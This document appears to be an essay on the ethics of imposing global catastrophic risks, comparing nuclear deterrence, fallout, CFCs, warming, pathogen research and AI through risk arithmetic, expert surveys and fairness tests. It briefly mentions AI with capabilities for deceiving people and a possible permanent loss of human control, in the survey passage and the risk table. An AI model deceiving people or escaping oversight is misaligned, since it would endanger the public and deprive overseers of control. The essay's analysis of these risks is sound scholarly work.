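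American regulators ran into this problem in the 1980s, after a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical that causes cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency read the ruling as requiring it to decide what level of risk was acceptable, so it surveyed the health risks society faces and the standards various institutions had set. It found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff thinks this variation was appropriate, because making the same demands of very different technologies would ignore the technologies' benefits.

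He proposed his own test, that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is stricter than requiring total benefits to exceed total risks, and deterrence might well fail it. To pass, deterrence would have to leave the farmer in Paraguay better off than she would be without the arsenals. If it does not, it is a poor precedent for imposing other risks.

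### Choosing the precedents

Anyone who argues from common practice also has to decide which practices to count. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) observed that almost nobody would tolerate a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor with the kind of risk that people in the field attribute to AI. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not yet know how to make it safe.

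Companies develop aircraft, drugs and AI and sell them to the public, so in some ways aircraft and drugs are closer to AI than nuclear deterrence is. They differ from AI in the reach of the danger, since a faulty aircraft kills only the people aboard and some on the ground. But it would be odd to treat a technology more leniently because its dangers reach further. Anyone who defends AI by citing deterrence needs to explain why the tolerated case should count as a precedent and the regulated ones should not. Common practice also includes the pauses in research on dangerous pathogens and two older cases in which governments stopped something they had long allowed.

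### Fallout

Between 1945 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off more than 400 nuclear explosions above ground, and winds carried the fallout around the world. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. Researchers later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in the baby teeth of American children.

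In August 1963 three great powers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and more than a hundred states soon joined them. A year earlier, someone could have made a good argument from precedent for further testing, because the three powers had been doing it openly for years and most other governments had not tried to stop them.

France did not sign, and from 1966 it tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ in May 1973. Australia claimed the right to decide for itself whether its people should be exposed to radiation from artificial sources. This is about as close as any government has come to arguing in court that a risk was wrongful because the people exposed to it had not consented. France refused to take part in the case. It had told Australia that the fallout was negligible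 and that, without proven damage, the tests broke no rule of international law.

France could also have accused Australia of inconsistency, because Britain had exploded twelve nuclear devices on Australian territory between 1952 and 1957. Australia could have replied that its government had agreed to the British tests but not to the French ones. That reply is weaker when applied to the Aboriginal people who lived near the British test sites, because nobody had asked them.

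In June 1973 the Court ruled, by eight votes to six, that until the case was decided France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France held two more series of tests anyway. It then announced that it would test only underground, and in December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that this promise was binding and left nothing to decide. The Court never ruled on whether Australia had a right to refuse the fallout. The case is therefore not legal authority for requiring consent, but it shows a government giving up a tolerated practice while its neighbours were objecting to it in court.

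### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular from the 1930s for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they seemed unusually safe. They do not burn and are not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but other uses continued to grow.

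British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol that developed countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Once the evidence became clear, they strengthened the agreement to require a nearly complete phase-out, which developed countries had to finish by 1996. Developing countries received more time, as well as money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

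In 1986, a CFC manufacturer could truthfully have said that people had used CFCs for half a century, that nearly every household in rich countries benefited from them, and that governments allowed coal-burning, which also changed the atmosphere. These would have been bad reasons to keep making CFCs.

A defender of the argument from precedent might reply that both bans required little sacrifice. The three powers could keep developing weapons by testing underground, which the treaty allowed, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. On this view, governments stopped taking each risk when they no longer had much to gain from it, and never decided that they needed anyone's consent.

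This is probably a fair account of their motives, but it doesn't help the argument from precedent. A bomb exploded in the atmosphere in 1964 would have been no more dangerous than an identical one in 1962. If governments stopped tolerating the danger because they had found an alternative, then their earlier toleration depended on the lack of one, as Fischhoff's account predicts. That toleration did not establish a level of fallout that anyone could impose in future. Governments could also have stopped earlier, since the three powers voluntarily suspended their tests from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

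### Inheriting a danger and creating one

Many old buildings have asbestos in their walls. If it is in good condition, leaving it alone can be safer than tearing it out, because breaking it up releases fibres that cause cancer. This does not justify putting asbestos in new walls.

Nuclear arsenals are something like the asbestos, because a leader who takes office today did not create them, and disarming alone might tempt an enemy to attack. Similarly, a government that banned fossil fuels tomorrow would cut off power to hospitals and ruin harvests that depend on tractors and fertilizer. These are good excuses for not stopping at once, but much weaker excuses for not reducing the danger over time. They do not excuse adding to it unnecessarily, since a government that builds a new type of warhead or opens a new coalfield did not inherit the danger it adds.

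The excuse is harder to apply to an AI model that nobody has built. A company that decides not to train it has nothing to dismantle, and its customers can keep using the models they already have. In this respect, AI development is closer to an experiment on a dangerous virus than to deterrence. The company might reply that a less careful rival would build the model instead, so stopping alone would be as dangerous as disarming alone. That could be true, but the argument would then depend on what rivals would do, and the precedent of nuclear weapons would add no support to it.

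The better nuclear comparison is with the decision to build the first bomb. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but most of his colleagues stayed, and the project tested its bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Häggström treats that test as a forerunner of the choices AI companies now make. He compares the physicists' report on whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself and that further research was needed. The physicists went ahead with their test, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, without waiting for the answers.

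Neither event ended in catastrophe, but that does not make either a useful precedent. If the taxi driver jumped the bridge without asking and landed safely, that would not give the next driver a reason to do the same.

### Whether there is room for another risk

Existing risks, which the argument from precedent uses to justify a new one, might equally be a reason to refuse it, because people can bear only so much danger in total. Shrader-Frechette calls a version of this problem the contributors dilemma. Regulators allow many carcinogens because each is supposedly harmless at the permitted dose, although together they may kill a great many people.

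She illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

The argument from precedent can be repeated. Suppose people tolerate a technology that carries a 0.1 percent chance of global catastrophe each year, or about 10 percent over a century. If tolerating it justifies a second technology with the same risk, then tolerating both justifies a third. With ten such technologies, the chance of catastrophe within a century is about 63 percent, even though none is riskier than the first. Preventing this requires a limit on the total risk, which the argument from precedent does not provide.

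If existing dangers have a chance *e* of destroying civilization this century, a new, independent danger with a chance *r* of doing so raises the total risk by *r* × (1 − *e*). A 2 percent risk therefore adds 1.8 percentage points if the existing risk is 10 percent, but only 1 point if it is 50 percent. Measured by expected losses, the same new danger does less harm in a more dangerous world, because civilization is more likely to be destroyed anyway. People who already live under the threat of nuclear war could reasonably object to using this as a reason to endanger them again, because their complaint is about the total risk that others have imposed on them, which each new danger increases.

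A new technology might also reduce existing dangers, which is part of Aaronson's reason for tolerating a 2 percent risk from AI. Suppose that other dangers have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization this century, and that AI would halve this while adding 2 percent of its own. The total would fall to about 7 percent. If AI left the other dangers unchanged, the total would rise to nearly 12 percent. So the case for building AI depends on how much it would reduce the other dangers, and the fact that people have tolerated those dangers doesn't show how much that would be.

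## How do the sizes of the risks compare, and how well are they known?

The argument from precedent depends on the risks being comparable in size, but estimates of global risks seldom measure the same thing. Estimates of nuclear risk usually give the chance that a war starts in a particular year. Climate scientists give a range of temperatures for the end of the century. AI researchers often give a single percentage, sometimes without saying which years it covers or whether it refers to extinction or something milder.

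### From one year to many

If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of disaster within 50 years is about 39 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and about 5 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent.

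Comparing the probabilities of two risks can mislead if they cover different periods. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 percent chance per year and an AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance per century. Over a century, the chance of nuclear war comes to 63 percent, about six times the AI figure. The events may also differ in size, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

Physicists make mistakes like this too. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined a dispute over whether a particle collider in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and added that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, running the collider for that long would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.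 The group's figure was only an upper limit, and the real risk may well have been zero.

### Nuclear war

In July 2026 the physicist David Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about 2 percent a year, twice his figure for the end of the twentieth century. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years". A 2 percent yearly chance does add up to a 50 percent chance after about 34 years, but in an interview quoted by NDTV, Gross called the estimate crude and not rigorous. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* then restated his half-life as a 50 percent chance that our species will be extinct, which would follow only if every nuclear war killed everyone.

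In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimates by elimination that the risk of a full-scale nuclear war is about 1 percent a year, or more loosely 0.3 to 3 percent. He thinks 10 percent is too high because the world has survived some sixty years of deterrence. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low because deterrence would then be expected to last about 1,000 years, and in that time he would expect around ten crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones.

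The upper limit is much better supported than the lower one. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving sixty years would be about 1 in 560. That chance would be 55 percent at an annual risk of 1 percent and 94 percent at 0.1 percent, so survival alone hardly distinguishes between the two lower risks. Hellman's lower limit depends on how close the crises came to war. Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, distrusts such calculations and thinks the near misses are enough to show that the risk is unacceptable. In one near miss, during the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine captain under American attack ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before others talked him out of it.

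Other estimates are mostly lower. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus estimated a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. A sample of the American public answered 10 percent.

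Some of the disagreement arises because surveys asked about different events. Williams and colleagues convert the results of a 2005 survey about any nuclear attack to a probability of 2.2 percent a year, and those of a 2015 survey about a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War to 0.45 percent a year. But the experts and superforecasters in 2024 answered the same question, and their estimates differed by a factor of five. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, regards both the likelihood and the consequences as highly uncertain, and writes that assessments of the likelihood are "largely based on intuition" and range from zero to certainty.

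Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, compares the world's arsenals to a device with two knobs, which set its yearly chance of going off and its explosive power. Scientists disagree about how destructive a nuclear war would be as well as how likely it is, and the dispute over destructiveness is mainly about famine. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modelled harvests after soot from burning cities had filled the upper atmosphere. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people within two years, and that one between India and Pakistan could starve about 250 million to more than 2 billion, depending on the number and size of the weapons. Both estimates assume that international trade in food stops.

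The result depends heavily on how much soot rises above the rain clouds. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found little cooling, because most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Researchers who predict famine replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material. The amount of soot that rises above the clouds may matter more to the farmer in Paraguay than whether the yearly chance of war is 0.3 or 1 percent, because it affects whether a distant war would harm her at all.

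### Warming

Climate change differs from the other dangers because much of its harm is nearly certain. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. The uncertainty is about how much worse the harm could get.

In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, with a smaller chance of less than 2 or more than 5. If emissions follow a middle path, it expects warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by the end of this century. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 estimate for existing policies, 2.8°C, falls within that range.

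Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had neglected the most extreme outcomes of climate change. The climate may be more sensitive than expected, thawing soils and dying forests could release more carbon, and crop failures could set off wars. They considered worldwide collapse, and even eventual extinction, plausible enough to study. Kent had suggested earlier that the small risk of catastrophic change might matter more than the damage that was more likely.

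Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied to Kemp's team that researchers already pay a great deal of attention to extreme futures. Many studies use a scenario with about 4.4°C of warming by 2100, which requires far more coal than the world now seems likely to burn. This is a good reason to doubt the highest emissions, but the climate could still be unusually sensitive. Researchers have not agreed on a probability of collapse.

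### Escape from a laboratory

Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published the best-known estimate for pathogen research in 2014. They began with American records of staff infections in high-containment laboratories, which implied about a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Models of a flu virus that spreads easily gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance each year that a laboratory working with such a virus would cause a pandemic. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

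Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam ferret experiments, replied in 2015 that general accident records were a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory, because its staff were vaccinated and had extra protective equipment. He calculated that it would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had multiplied together the assumed benefits of many precautions without data to support them. The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier was right that laboratories vary, but his number is hard to believe, because over such a long period human error and broken rules would surely matter more than the equipment.

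The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. On the 2014 estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 how likely people are to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The higher figure shows that the risks from pathogens and from AI overlap, so adding separate estimates would count some disasters twice.

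### Artificial intelligence

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks in their own areas of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming they took practical, cost-effective ones.

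The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. They estimated that practical measures would lower this to 12 percent. The same measures would lower the risk from weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 percent, and the risk from an unsafe race between developers from about 17 to 7 percent. Even with these measures, the experts put all 24 risks at 5 percent or more.

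These startling numbers are based on a broad definition of "catastrophic." It includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, such as the one Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005, and intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts were not proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The 24 figures also cannot be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a disaster that kills about 800 million people. The survey gives some evidence that experts consider serious harm likely, but weaker evidence of how likely they consider mass death.

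Individual researchers have estimated the chance of extinction itself. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but that need not mean extinction. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can use "10 percent" to mean that they are enormously uncertain.

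The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Nobody has a record of past AI extinctions or a tested theory that predicts them, whereas insurers can count past car crashes and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, is also sceptical, because each detail added to a story about AI taking over makes the story less likely to be true, even if it sounds more believable.

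Both objections weaken the case for any particular number, but they do not show that the risk is small. A company that used them to dismiss a 10 percent estimate would have just as little support for an estimate of one in a million.

### The four dangers together

| Danger | Probability | Worst case | Reversibility | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 10 million deaths or more by 2045: 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) (Williams and colleagues, 2024) | Over 5 billion deaths from famine (Xia and colleagues, 2022) | Cooling fades after a decade or so (Xia and colleagues, 2022) | Largely intuition (Scouras, 2019) |
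| Greenhouse emissions | Likely 2.1–3.5°C by 2100 on a middle path (IPCC, 2021) | Worldwide collapse, possibly extinction (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) | Seas stay higher for thousands of years (IPCC, 2021) | Strong for likely warming (IPCC, 2021), weak for extremes (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) |
| Pathogen research | Pandemic per laboratory-year: 0.01–0.1% (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) or 1 in 33 billion (Fouchier, 2015) | 1.4 billion deaths (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) | Nobody can recall a virus once it spreads worldwide (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) | Incomplete accident records (GAO, 2026) |
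| AI | "Catastrophic" harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030: 21.5%, or 12% with practical measures (Saeri and colleagues, 2026) | Extinction (Hubinger in Axios, 2026) | Possibly permanent loss of control (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in Axios, 2026) | Expert opinion without past cases (Saeri and colleagues, 2026) |

The probabilities in the table cannot be ranked because they cover different events and periods. A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a fairer comparison because it asked about several dangers using the same definitions. Experts thought AI was the most likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, with a 12 percent chance, compared with 8 percent for nuclear weapons and 3 percent for engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, at about 4 percent, compared with about 2 percent for AI and about 1 percent for engineered pathogens. Both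 groups put AI first for extinction. The experts gave it a 3 percent chance, compared with about 0.6 percent for nuclear war, and the superforecasters gave it 0.4 percent, compared with less than 0.1 percent.

These forecasts are more than four years old, and both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to give their low estimates of extinction risk from AI less weight than their nuclear estimates, though it does not prove the AI estimates wrong.

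### Two proposed ceilings

Estimating a risk does not determine how much risk anyone may impose. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would supposedly have stopped the project if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere had been greater than three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower, the article said. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

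Several things cast doubt on the story. Kent finds no calculation that could have produced the number. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives different odds, one in three million. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Compton recalled deciding with Robert Oppenheimer in 1942 that they needed more experiments, but nobody had measured the relevant reactions by the time of the test. The written report on the question dates from 1946, a year after the test, and found that the heated air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

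Kent thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. If so, the figure reflects only the risk that one scientist was willing to accept in a war against Nazi Germany.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares the risk of extinction with the risk of a nuclear meltdown. In Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he reasons that if an acceptable chance of a reactor meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In testimony reported by PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he also compared one in 100 million a year with the background risk from asteroids.

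Koch makes the comparison differently in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, writing that some chief executives' estimate of one in ten is ten million times the limit of one in 100 million. But this compares a one-off chance with a yearly limit. If the 10 percent covers a decade, the risk is about 1 percent a year, or about a million times the limit. If it covers a century, the risk is about 100,000 times the limit. The estimated risk is therefore still far above the limit after correcting the error.

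Russell's limit on the risk of killing everyone is less strict than it sounds. It is only ten to a hundred times tighter than the limit for meltdowns, most of which would kill far fewer than a million people. Kent started from a British rule for radioactive waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. He scaled this up to the whole population and got a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year, ten million times stricter than Russell's. Like Shrader-Frechette, he rejects limits based on natural hazards such as asteroids.

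No developer could show from experience that its system met either limit. It would need about 300 million years without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one is below one in 100 million. It would have to base the assurance on an understanding of how the system works, and Russell says nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to do that.

### If nobody survives

The ranking of the risks also depends on whether killing everyone is much worse than killing almost everyone. The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time.

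Torres calls this a further-loss view because it counts a loss beyond the deaths. For a utilitarian, that loss is all the happiness future people would have had. Others count the loss of unfinished projects such as science, or of what may be the universe's only beings able to tell right from wrong.

Torres holds the opposing "equivalence view", that extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in bringing it about, because once no people remain, nobody is worse off for humanity's absence. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism. People who never exist cannot reject a principle, so if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody alive suffered from it, the extinction that followed would wrong no one.

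Many people would find it sad if humanity ended, however peacefully, and this is a weakness of the equivalence view. The further-loss view also has a weakness, since its verdict depends on guesses about the distant future. For example, Kent's admittedly crude estimate of the number of future lives on Earth, 10¹⁷, is ten times Bostrom's.

Suppose one danger has a 5 percent chance of killing 5 billion people, and another has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 250 million and 80 million, so on the equivalence view the first danger is about three times as bad. If future lives count equally, and extinction would prevent even 100 billion of them, the second danger's expected loss is more than a billion lives, which makes it about four times as bad as the first. Two people could therefore accept the same probabilities and still disagree, with the one who holds the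 equivalence view thinking nuclear war a graver danger than AI and the other thinking the opposite.

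## Who gains from each risk, and is the exchange fair?

Two risks of the same size can differ in what the people exposed get in return. Hansson builds this into his answer to the problem of paralysis. He starts from the view that everyone has a moral right that others not endanger them, and asks what could override it. He tries five rules in turn, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. They would allow someone to expose a person to a risk only if:

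1. the benefits outweigh the risk, whoever receives them;
2. the benefits to that person outweigh the risk;
3. the second rule allows it, or several people run the same risk under a shared system that benefits that person more than it endangers her;
4. the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage;
5. that system is also equitable.

The first rule would allow a factory that enriches all of Sweden even if the people living near it bore all the health risk. The second would protect those people but would again let anyone block ordinary activities. Hansson doesn't benefit from strangers driving around Stockholm, so he could forbid them to drive, and they could forbid him for the same reason.

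Under the third rule, you and I can drive without asking each other's permission because, although we endanger each other, we can both get to work. The fourth rule extends this to exchanges of different risks. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while people near a distant factory bear a risk for something you do use. The rule also covers people who never drive but whose food arrives by lorry.

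Hansson's fifth rule deals with a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. Everyone gains, but he thinks the workers also have a right to a fair share of the gains. His test is therefore stricter than Fischhoff's, which requires only that everyone gain on balance.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open how widely to draw the "system". If the system is the whole industrial economy, the owner of a factory that poisons a river could argue that the economy has made everyone downstream richer. A sensible version of the test would compare each risk with safer ways of getting most of the same benefits, since the economy could presumably have made those people nearly as rich without the poison.

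### Peace for the bystanders

Driving is a fair exchange of risks partly because anyone may drive. Nuclear deterrence is not open to every country. Paraguay, for example, promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, so it cannot impose on Americans the risk that the American arsenal imposes on Paraguayans. This restriction is reasonable because a world with a hundred nuclear states would be more dangerous for everyone, but it means that deterrence can pass Hansson's test only if it gives people in countries like Paraguay some other benefit. Its defenders say that it gives them peace.

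Suppose a conventional war between great powers would have a 2 percent chance of starting each year without deterrence and no chance with it. If such a war would give the farmer in Paraguay a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, mostly through shortages, deterrence spares her a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000. But suppose deterrence also creates a 0.25 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that would give her a 1 in 10 chance of starving. That adds a yearly risk of 25 in 100,000, so deterrence leaves her much worse off. She might gain if the soot from burning cities stayed low in the atmosphere and no famine followed.

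States that have joined the 2017 nuclear ban treaty deny that deterrence benefits them at all. Their December 2026 declaration, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, said that deterrence policies "undermine nuclear disarmament and global security". Finland at least has a promise of protection in return for the danger it accepted, while Paraguay has none.

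### Necessities and luxuries

The argument that nearly everyone has benefited is stronger for fossil fuels. They power hospitals and tractors, and people who have never owned a car still gain from cheaper food and medicine. But the richest tenth of the world's people cause roughly half of all emissions, the poorest half cause about a tenth, and some 700 million people have no electricity.

In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the American philosopher Henry Shue distinguished emissions that people need to survive or live decently from those that serve less important wants, and proposed treating the two differently. His later paper, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, explained that he wanted to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. Market schemes such as tradable permits might have priced them out of energy while richer people paid and carried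 on as before. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes his principle that it is unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries.

Shue's distinction fits Hansson's test well. I may burn gas to keep my family warm, and you may burn it to cook. Each of us would lose more by giving up this permission than we would gain if the other stopped. A weekend shopping trip by plane is hard to justify by a similar exchange, because it adds to the danger for people in Nauru who will never take such a trip.

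Whether something is a necessity depends partly on circumstances. Someone in a suburb without buses may need a car that a city dweller does not. Shue now thinks clean energy can be as affordable as fossil fuel. Where people can get it, they no longer need to burn coal for electricity, so an exchange that was once fair can stop being fair.

In *After You*, Shue (1994) worked through the arithmetic of dividing emissions between rich and poor. Suppose rich people emit 30 billion tonnes a year and poor people 10 billion. If the poor need to emit 15 billion to escape poverty, the rich must cut to 25 billion to stop the total from growing. If the total has to fall to 30 billion, the rich must cut to 15 billion. Even then, poor people would have to accept far lower emissions than the rich have had, a sacrifice that Shue thought nobody in recorded history had chosen. He concluded that the rich should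 start cutting at once and at their own expense, whether or not a treaty required it.

### Knowledge and vaccines

Research on dangerous pathogens offers knowledge that everyone can in principle share. But if safer methods could produce the same knowledge, the experiments are a bad exchange even for people in the countries that run them. The GAO's experts could not agree whether the research had helped to produce any vaccines or treatments.

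Useful knowledge may also not reach many of the people who bore the risk. In early 2007 Indonesia, where H5N1 had killed dozens of people, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization because a foreign company was using one to develop a vaccine. Its health minister objected that Indonesians were supplying the virus but would be unable to afford the vaccine. In 2011 the organization's members agreed that manufacturers who use shared flu samples must give something in return, such as a portion of their pandemic vaccines.

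That agreement rewards countries for supplying viruses, not for bearing the risk of a laboratory accident. A virus that escaped from a laboratory in Rotterdam could kill people in Jakarta as easily as people in Amsterdam, but the Dutch would probably get a vaccine first. At the end of 2021, after a year of COVID-19 vaccination, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

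### The case for going ahead with AI

AI might pass Hansson's test if each person alive could expect to gain more from it than they risk. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that a society can consent to anything, relies on benefits of this kind. Bostrom (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases, reverse ageing, make them much richer and help to prevent wars.

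His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so few would die each year that they could expect about 1,400 more years. Suppose that building it also has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately. Life expectancy then rises if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. The first two rows of the table are Bostrom's, and the others apply his method to other people.

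| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Life expectancy rises if the risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average person, cure for ageing | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Average person, modest progress | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Healthy 20-year-old, modest progress | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 80-year-old, modest progress | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| Average person who never gets the new medicine | 40 | 40 | 0% |

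Bostrom also argues from fairness. Old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the most to gain from superintelligence, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want it sooner. On this view, a comfortable 30-year-old who asks for a delay is asking dying people to wait for her sake. This is a serious challenge to the assumption that only investors gain from faster development.

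He does not recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. His later models allow time for safety research. He suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully. He considers only the interests of people already alive and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Doubts about the bargain

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for accelerating AI "abhorrent", although at 58 he has more to gain from speed than most of the people it endangers. A risk worth taking for people alive today may also be bad for humanity. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than is rational for humanity as a whole.

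Hansson's paper gives a reason to distrust this expected-value arithmetic. Choosing the option with the best expected result makes sense for risks like those seat belts address, because luck evens out over thousands of accidents and the rule with the lower expected toll does save lives. Luck cannot even out when a single event kills everyone, and Hansson gives nuclear war as an example. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. When he allows for this reluctance, the best delays in his model become somewhat longer, but the policy does not change much.

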